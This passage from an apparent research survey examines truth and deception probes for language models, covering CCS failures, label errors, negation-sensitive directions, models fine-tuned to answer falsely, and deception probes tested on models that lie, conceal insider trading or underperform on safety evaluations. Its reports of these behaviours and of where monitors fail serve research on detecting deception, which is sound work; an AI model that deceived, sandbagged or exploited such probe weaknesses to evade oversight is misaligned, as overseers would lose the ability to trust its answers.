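These methods sometimes did better than the others, and the PCA ensembles were the only ones to resist the political feature in LIAR. But none worked reliably across the three conditions. The PCA ensemble with easy-to-hard weights ranked the mathematics solutions poorly when they were mixed with political claims. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble to equal variance, so that those along prominent directions wouldn't dominate, lowered accuracy when the professor's opinion was present.

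Each approach relies on an assumption that can fail. A consensus helps only if the probes' errors don't mostly come from the same distracting feature. Easy labels can exclude a feature only if it varies in the easy data, so number comparisons can't exclude features that depend on the mention of a politician or professor.

### Why these failures go unnoticed

The output of CCS gives little sign that it has found the wrong feature. The loss can be low, because many features other than truth satisfy it, and the probabilities can be confident. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, and it appeared in the experiment with random words, but the runs on Chinchilla agreed in the experiment with Alice's explicit opinion.

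Farquhar and colleagues exposed the failures above by changing the prompt and checking whether the probe's answers changed with it. They propose such tests as sanity checks for future methods. However, the tests only cover features that researchers think of, and a real dataset may contain others.

A few labels from the task would often be enough to discover the problem. If Alice's opinion is independent of the sentiment, a probe that tracks her opinion is right about half the time, and has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more of 20 labelled reviews right. But people most need label-free methods for tasks they can't label. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A bad probe there might go undetected until it fails catastrophically.

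Labels for only the easier part of a task can be misleading. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, the affected probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. Someone who could label only those other topics would have found the probes accurate and missed the errors.

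## When a labelled probe learns a feature other than truth

Labels prevent many of the failures in the previous section. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews at random, each word followed positive and negative reviews about equally often. A supervised probe that detected which word was added would get about half of its training labels wrong, so its loss would be high. But labels don't prevent a probe from learning another feature that matches them. If every true statement in a training set were short and every false one long, a probe that detected length would have as low a loss as one that detected truth.

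A probe can learn a feature that only partly matches the truth labels. The difference in means picks up every feature whose average differs between the true and the false training statements. Logistic regression gives weight to such a feature only if doing so improves its predictions, which is likely when the activations encode truth weakly.

### Random and systematic label errors

Wrong labels can make another feature match the labels better than truth does, depending on which statements are mislabelled. Suppose a model's activations encode both whether a statement is true and whether most people believe it. In a set of 1,000 statements, half of them true, the two features agree on 900. The other 100 are misconceptions, 50 of them falsehoods that most people believe and 50 truths that most people reject.

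Now suppose the labellers get 10% of the labels wrong, either at random or because they share the misconceptions and mislabel exactly those 100 statements. The table shows how many labels each feature matches.

| Feature | Random mistakes | Shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | 900 | 900 |
| Whether people believe it | 820 | 1,000 |

If the labellers make random mistakes, popular belief matches 810 labels on the ordinary statements but only 10 on the misconceptions, so truth fits the labels better. Popular belief matches every label if the labellers instead share the misconceptions.

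The same thing happens to the probe's direction. Write each activation as (t, m), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and m is 1 for statements that people believe and −1 for the rest. With correct labels, the difference in means points along (1, 0.8). Random mistakes at a rate ε multiply this vector by 1 − 2ε, which shortens it but keeps its direction. For ε = 0.1, it becomes (0.8, 0.64). A falsehood that people believe has the activation (−1, 1) and scores −0.8 + 0.64 = −0.16, so the probe still classifies it as false. If the labels instead follow shared misconceptions, the direction becomes (0.8, 1), and the same falsehood scores 0.2, so the probe classifies it as true. Given enough data, logistic regression would learn the direction (1, 0) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second.

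More labels from the same people would help with the random mistakes, which a probe can memorise when it has too few labels, but not with the misconceptions. A test set labelled by the same people wouldn't expose the problem either, because the belief probe would score 100% on it and a perfect truth probe only 90%.

### Testing probes on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether a classifier trained on plain statements still works when statements are negated. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's nonlinear classifier on the 60-layer LLaMA-30B and kept the best of ten classifiers for each test. They negated statements about science and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

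| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, some negations in training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, some negations in training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

In the rows where the training set included negated statements, those statements were on the other topic, and the set also contained the plain version of every test statement. The classifier still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training set but not beyond it.

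An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the negation must have reversed part of the signal the classifier used. If adding "not" had left its outputs unchanged, the classifier would have been right about 18% of the time on the negated facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At layer 56, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. It had learned to detect the negation, even though they had normalised the two groups separately.

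These figures come from a CCS probe with a hidden layer of 100 units. Centring gives both groups the same average score under any linear probe, but a probe with a hidden layer can still separate them by differences in how their activations are spread. The clean split between plain and negated statements is therefore weak evidence about linear CCS, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results across the variants they tried.

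### Why labels may never isolate truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better training data can't fully solve the problem. They compare the probe to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand in the background. Researchers can correct that classifier with pictures of cows on sand. A truth probe is harder to correct because its training set can only contain statements that people can label with confidence. This excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the remaining statements, "true" almost coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". Researchers can find data to rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label reliably.

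Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or trade on them. A probe's answers could likewise be accurate without meeting the requirement of use that Herrmann and Levinstein later set out. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, since keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

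### Two directions for truth

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negated statements by a second direction in the activations. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

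A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements, where p is always 1, learns the sum t_G + t_P. After centring, a negated statement has the activation τ(t_G − t_P), so its score is

τ(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

Whether the probe also works on negated statements depends only on which vector is longer. It works if t_G is longer. If the two are equally long, the score contains no information about whether a negated statement is true. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones. In the following example, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2).

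| Statement | True? | Activation | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 (wrong) | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 3 (wrong) | −1 |

Adding negated statements to the training set cancels t_P only if there are as many of them as affirmative statements. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, the difference in means points along t_G + (2q − 1)t_P. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, which would leave 93% of t_P in place. The formula doesn't strictly apply to their nonlinear classifier, but it may explain why the extra data helped so little.

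Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements combined. The AUROC for t_P on held-out topics was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Schouten and Bloem's label-free search on city statements found a similar pair of directions. Like t_P, their second direction separated statements by whether they would be true without the word "not".

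A probe can also learn a feature that correlates with truth only within one topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements but failed on other topics, evidently because it relied on such a feature. They therefore use equal numbers of statements from each topic.

### Results outside the training data

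Bürger and colleagues built a probe from this account, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It estimates t_G, learns a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, and fits a logistic regression to the scores along both directions. The second score lets the threshold differ between the two kinds of statement. All the probes in the table were trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The figures are accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations across training samples.

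| Probe | Unseen topics | Role-played replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Difference in means | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

The replies come from scenarios in which the model plays, for example, an estate agent whose house has termites. Bürger and colleagues kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. Logistic regression did best on unseen topics, but it caught only 57% of the lies (standard deviation 26 points). Its AUROC was about 0.86, compared with almost 1 along t_G, so a better threshold could not have closed the gap. TTPD's few errors were mostly due to its threshold.

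The model mostly lied in scenarios that gave it a reason to, so a probe could score well by detecting the incentive. Bürger and colleagues therefore checked the probes on honest answers the model gave despite an incentive to lie. The difference in means classified 100% of them correctly, TTPD 82%, CCS 77% and logistic regression 62%. There were only six such answers, too few to show whether the probes were detecting the incentive.

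TTPD was also better than logistic regression and CCS on statements joined by "and" or "or", which none of the probes had been trained on. This advantage may not hold everywhere, because Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that TTPD's outputs closely resembled those of the difference in means on several other datasets, and left TTPD out of their main comparison.

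### Layers and models

The relative strength of the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both.

Measurements of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and t_G dominated in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth directions.

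Bao and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-trained version. They therefore attribute the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found to inconsistent representations in weaker models rather than to the probing technique.

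They count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient standard. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a deeper layer might have given better transfer. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model and still got reversed answers. Their result fits Bao and colleagues' view that older models represent negation less consistently.

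### The effect of earlier sentences

A probe's score for a statement also depends on the text before the statement. Some of this dependence is desirable, because a relevant premise should make a claim more or less likely. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether irrelevant text also affects the score. They placed premises before answers to school science questions from EntailmentBank, then replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences.

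Relevant premises moved the probe's scores in the right direction. A logistic regression trained without any premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. But irrelevant premises often moved individual scores by similar amounts. The table shows how far they moved scores in Llama-2-7b, as a multiple of the relevant premise's effect, so 0 would be ideal.

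| Probe | Premises in training? | Random characters | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Difference in means | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| CCR (label-free) | No | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CCR (label-free) | Yes | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Contrast Consistent Reflection (CCR) is a variant of CCS that Schouten and colleagues introduced because it converges more reliably. Training with premises removed only about half of the unwanted effect for logistic regression and CCR.

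Context also makes "true" ambiguous. If a text calls a correct premise incorrect, the model could represent the premise as the text describes it or according to its own assessment. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction training made the probe's scores follow the text's assertions more closely. A high score may therefore mean that a claim follows from the text, even if the text is wrong.

Some changes of context do less damage. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Five worked examples in the prompt improved the probes' accuracy by almost the same amount even when three of the five were wrong. These probes generally ranked the answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found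 that a change of register left the truth direction largely intact, while negation and a change of corpus caused real failures.

### Harder tasks and other kinds of truth

A probe can transfer across topics and still fail when checking a statement takes more steps. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' probe for simple city statements also worked on negations and on two statements joined by "and", but not on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned.

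The same decline occurs in arithmetic. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. But the one-operation probe transferred well to city facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined statements. The number of steps may therefore matter more than the subject, although longer sentences could also explain part of the decline.

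Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of around 0.55, on answers the model had changed to agree with a user and on statements that followed the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that poor transfer shows only that a probe has missed the general ones.

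The dishonest-person test complicates this conclusion because the user asks for false statements, and Ying and colleagues therefore count true ones as lies. A perfect truth probe would have an AUROC of 0 on this test. The joint probe succeeds on it, so it detects something closer to honesty towards the user than to agreement with reference answers.

They could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a version of cosine similarity that takes the covariance of the test activations into account:

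w_A · Σw_B / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)].

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is unsurprising that a probe does well when its scores correlate with those of a probe trained for the task. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56).

### Separating truth from what accompanies it

The most direct test for a correlated feature is to make it disagree with truth. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for three features:

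- Likelihood: worked examples and a scoring rule in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds a false answer more likely than a true one.
- A character's belief: the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)", which breaks the rule, to "[11]", which follows it.

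Each of the eight tested linear probes from earlier work on truth, lying and deception failed at least one test. Many probably learned the wrong feature because the honest answers in their training data were also the likely or compliant ones. Some of the training datasets used different system prompts for honest and dishonest examples, so a probe could predict the label from the prompt alone.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, to which they added answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests and did best overall. The added data closely resemble the compliance test, so success there is less impressive than on the other two, and features that nobody thought to test could still mislead the probe.

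The original training data may already contain the information needed for transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) restricted deception probes to a few principal components of their training activations. With 8 to 15 well-chosen components, a probe did nearly as well on a new dataset as one trained on that dataset. But the method used labels from the new dataset to choose the components.

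### Which of these failures CCS shares

CCS trains without labels, so labelling errors can't affect it directly. It could still learn a feature that tracks what people believe, because popular beliefs, like truths, are usually consistent under negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann make a broader claim, that negation consistency can't exclude "true and commonly believed" either, because the probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to 1. The probabilities do add up to 1, but the negation of "true and commonly believed" is "false or not commonly believed". A CCS probe would have to detect the first property in one text of a contrast pair and the second in the other. If it detected "true and commonly believed" in both, a truth that people reject would get two probabilities of 0, giving the maximum consistency loss of 1. The CCS loss therefore penalises some features that labels would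 not rule out.

The consistency term also penalises t_P if the contrast pairs are statements and their negations. In Bürger and colleagues' model, the two centred activations of such a pair are τ(t_G + t_P) and τ(−t_G + t_P), where τ is the truth value of the affirmative statement. A probe along t_P gives both texts the same score, but the consistency term requires opposite scores, which only t_G gives. CCS can therefore separate the two directions without labels, while a supervised probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot.

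CCS was less accurate than the supervised probes in both of Bürger and colleagues' tests, and its results varied more. In the EntailmentBank results, irrelevant premises affected CCR, a close relative of CCS, at least as much as they affected logistic regression. The contrast pairs can't correct this error because both texts in a pair follow the same premise. That premise can raise one answer's score and lower the other's while keeping the pair perfectly consistent.

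## Reading the truth from a model that answers falsely

A truth probe is most useful when a model's answers are wrong, because when they are correct people can just ask the model. Burns and colleagues tried to create this situation by starting each prompt with a misleading prefix of seven questions with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Language models tend to continue a text in the same style, so the prefix might lead a model to answer the next question wrongly even if it could have answered correctly.

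The prefix caused a large drop in only one of the six models, UnifiedQA. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and wordings.

| Method on UnifiedQA | No prefix | Misleading prefix |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers (calibrated zero-shot) | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS, encoder activations | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| CCS, decoder activations | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| CRC-TPC | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.8 | 90.1 |

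The prefix didn't affect CCS when it read the encoder. When CCS read the decoder, which produces the answer, it lost 7.5 points, almost as much as the model's own answers did. Logistic regression was as robust as CCS, so the robustness seems to come from the encoder's activations rather than from training without labels. Burns and colleagues appear to have trained the probes on prompts with the same prefix. If so, the test doesn't show whether a probe trained while the model answers well still works once the model starts giving wrong answers.

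It is also unclear whether the prefix misled the model or just confused it. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, perhaps because both kinds of prefix are unlike the text the model was trained on. On film reviews, the most likely next words without the prefix were "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, the most likely words were mostly irrelevant, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false answers. But a number isn't a plausible false answer to a question about a film review, and plausible false answers are the ones that would worry people.

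### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models to give plausible false answers, training each one separately on each of twelve datasets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models of this kind. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "12 + 31 = 53" true and "12 + 31 = 43" false. He judges a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

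The most important test trains a probe on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. The easy questions are the easiest quarter of a dataset, and the hard ones are the hardest quarter. For sums, difficulty is measured by the size of the smaller number. The test imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but have to rely on a probe for hard ones, which the model may answer falsely.

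Mallen and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer in Bob's prompts. This AUROC is measured against the correct answers, so it approximates how well the model's false answers track the truth. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on the last layer in Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover 0.17 / 0.34 = 50% of the gap. The PGR is negative if a probe does worse than the floor.

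PGR becomes meaningless when the floor and ceiling are almost equal. On a dataset about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, and CCS had a PGR of −668%. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROCs over all datasets before calculating the overall PGR.

They also had to choose a layer without looking at Bob's answers. Their earliest-informative-layer rule picks the first layer that does almost as well as the best one on held-out questions of the kind used for training. The rule prefers early layers because supervised probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output once Bob's name appeared.

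The table gives the PGR as a percentage. In the last column, the label-free probes were trained on both characters' questions at every difficulty level.

| Probe | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions | Everything to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | – |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | 85 | 72 | – |
| Difference in means, prompt only | 76 | 69 | – |
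| Logistic regression, prompt only | 81 | 68 | – |
| LDA, prompt only | 73 | 60 | – |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| CRC-TPC | 66 | 54 | 36 |

Every method recovered more than half of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. The best one, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, compared with about 0.71 for CCS. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's prompts, it recovered 98% of the gap. The activations therefore still encoded the correct answers almost fully when the model answered falsely, and the difficulty is finding them without correct labels for Bob's prompts.

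CCS and CRC-TPC rarely followed the model's output, even in later layers, and their AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted their AUROC on Bob's hard ones well. A supervised probe, by contrast, could do very well on Alice's questions and then track Bob's errors. Good results on questions people can check are therefore a better reason to trust a CCS probe elsewhere than a supervised one, but CCS probes were less likely to achieve them.

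### Why CCS does worse with all the data

CCS needs no labels, so a user would normally train it on the same questions they want answered. The last column of the table tests this case. The PGR of CCS falls from 54% to 15% (an AUROC of about 0.58), and that of CRC-TPC falls to 36% (about 0.65). Mallen and colleagues conclude that neither method benefits directly from being label-free.

Even these results depend on labels. When the probes trained on everything, their sign was chosen using Alice's correct labels for the whole training set. A real user wouldn't have those labels and might get worse results. Choosing the sign this way also makes a wrong sign an unlikely explanation for the fall, although a sign that is right for the whole set could still be wrong for Bob's hard questions.

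Mallen and colleagues don't test an explanation, but their other results narrow the possibilities. Training on everything adds both hard questions and Bob's prompts. In the first column of the table, the training data already included Alice's hard questions, and CCS still recovered 66% of the gap. That test included Bob's easy questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Bob's prompts hurt CCS more than the hard questions do.

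One possible reason is that CCS learns what the character in the prompt would answer. With only Alice in the training set, this is the same as the truth. Adding Bob separates the two, but the character's answer still satisfies negation consistency as well as the truth does. Fine-tuning also taught the model to output the character's answer, which probably makes that answer prominent. CCS may instead learn a combination of the name and the answer word, as it did with "Banana" and "Shed" in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment.

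The two explanations predict different scores when Bob's answers are mostly the reverse of the truth. On hard subtraction questions, the floor was an AUROC of 0.37 and the ceiling 0.90. A probe that followed Bob's answers would score about 0.37, and one that only detected the name would score 0.5. CCS had a PGR of 10%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.42. This hints that some of the probes followed Bob's answers, but the figure is an average over models on one dataset. Comparing each probe's answers directly with Bob's would be a better check.

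The wording of the prompt also affects the size of the fall. Mallen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B with varied wordings, and also with a standard format that surrounds the varied text and ends by asking whether the statement is factually correct. In the table, each arrow runs from the PGR after training on Alice's easy questions to the PGR after training on everything, both in per cent.

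| Prompt | CCS | CRC-TPC |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | 67 → 23 | 59 → 35 |
| Varied wordings | −1 → −5 | 6 → −5 |
| Varied text with the standard question | 52 → 39 | 64 → 67 |

With the standard question, training on everything did not reduce CRC-TPC's performance, and it reduced CCS's much less than with a single wording. Asking about facts may make truth more prominent than the character's opinion. With varied wordings and without the standard question, both methods failed even on the easier test, while logistic regression on contrast pairs still recovered 83% of the gap. These results come from a single model, so the standard question may not help as much in other models.

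The probes can also be useful without giving the correct answer. For each question, Mallen and colleagues listed a probe's scores from all layers. They measured how these lists were distributed on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions whose lists were unusual. This anomaly detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.94 for the supervised probes, 0.91 for CRC-TPC and 0.90 for CCS. Sign ambiguity doesn't affect the detector, because its distance measure stays the same when all of a layer's scores change sign.

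The detector seems to respond at least partly to how the model arrives at its answer. If it responded only to the name "Bob", it should do equally well on every dataset, but it did worst on the three where the model behaved similarly for both characters.

### How planted errors differ from deception

A quirky model makes errors because its training data contained them. A model that deceives for its own ends would choose false statements that serve those ends, and might make them where nobody can check. A probe's success with Bob is therefore only limited evidence that it would catch such a model.

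In four of the twelve datasets, the prompt asks what the character thinks, for example whether Bob thinks that a city is in the Northern hemisphere. A model that has learned Bob's views and reports them is therefore answering correctly, even when those views are false. The correct answer to the underlying question might remain in the activations because the model does not need to treat Bob's view as fact.

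Mallen and colleagues also kept the fine-tuning light in their main experiments, restricting the weight changes so that most of the original model's computation stayed in place. When they allowed all the weights to change, the PGR of logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared, although that of CCS rose from 53% to 58%. They doubt that a model could keep a separate record of every character's knowledge in every context, because its activations have limited capacity.

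Mallen and colleagues point out that their test assumes the model is truthful wherever people can supply labels. A deceptive model might instead use the same untruthful process everywhere, and answer easy questions correctly only because people would notice errors. The training data would then contain no examples of the model simply reporting the truth. This is the human-simulator problem from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and labels for easy questions can't solve it.

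A model trained to say something false may not be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to represent the sky as green, or it might learn the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement hasn't failed. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs that their answers supposedly contradicted.

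They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and checked the reasoning. One model treats the user as female, and uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. When asked directly about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the answer and should deny it, then replies that it has no information. This is much closer to a lie than Bob's arithmetic, but the researchers still supplied the motive.

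### Deception probes in chat models

Recent work mostly uses supervised probes to detect deception instead of truth. The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). In their main training set, each statement is true and appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. A logistic regression learns to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement.

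Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* why such a probe can't simply learn truth. The statement is identical under both instructions, and the training data leave out its last five tokens. For "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", the probe therefore isn't trained on the activations at the words that settle whether the claim is true. It can learn only the effect of the instruction, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as an intention to deceive. In new conversations, the probe scores the tokens of a reply and averages the scores.

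According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated this work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught to 73.2%.

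Even a false-positive rate of 1% is high if deception is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are deceptive. A probe with the corrected performance would catch 732 of them but also flag 9,990 honest replies, so only about one in 15 flagged replies would be deceptive. AUROC can hide this problem because it covers every threshold, while a monitor needs a strict one.

*AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsified information from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. It read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of what Gemini agents had done, so it could detect signs of deception in the records but not anything the Gemini agents computed and left out of them.

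Probes often do much worse on new kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues took a probe that used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions and tested it on ten datasets with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its mean AUROC was 0.689, and it scored 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to misstate facts it could otherwise state correctly. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did separate honest from deceptive replies.

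The instruction used in training had by far the largest effect on performance. Across 2,000 probes, it explained 70.6% of the variation, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers. The best single instruction raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this choice used the test results. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception they want to catch and train a probe for it. They also cite findings that the original kind of probe often flags fiction and role-play, which would be a nuisance in an ordinary chatbot.

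Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even poorer transfer on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tested six kinds of probe on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies and honest replies that chat models wrote. The transferred probes had average AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.93 for probes trained within each set. One of the six kinds used separate directions for truth and for negation, following Bürger and colleagues, but it scored 0.48, so negation is not the main obstacle in these cases.

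The worst results came from replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Whether the denial is a lie depends only on what the model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama-3.3-70B the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these replies, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, so a probe can also do well here by detecting the wording.

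Al Zami and colleagues removed the effect of wording by comparing lies and honest replies that consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They built a direction from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, with the same denial after each. This method needs no examples of lies. The direction separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. At a threshold that flags 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, all six detectors they compared caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

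In some tests, a probe for truth is more reliable than a probe for deceptive intent. Von Klinski and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The table shows the AUROC of three probes when each answer came after its original instructions, and when both answers came after the character's instructions.

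| Probe | Original instructions | Same character |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-pair probe | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Truth probe, trained on plain statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Truth probe, trained on statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |

The instruction-pair probe had apparently relied on the difference in instructions. The truth probe trained in chat format was almost unaffected, although it was trained only on statements about cities and translations. The test is for factual correctness rather than deceptive intent, which favours truth probes. For example, a character who sincerely believes that the Earth is flat says something false without trying to deceive anyone.

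Lies were harder still to detect in Cooney and colleagues' 13 models. On models told to lie, the activation probes and a classifier that uses output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the lies and the honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. On the models trained to lie, the two detectors from earlier work fell to 0.50 and 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "Did you lie?", scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

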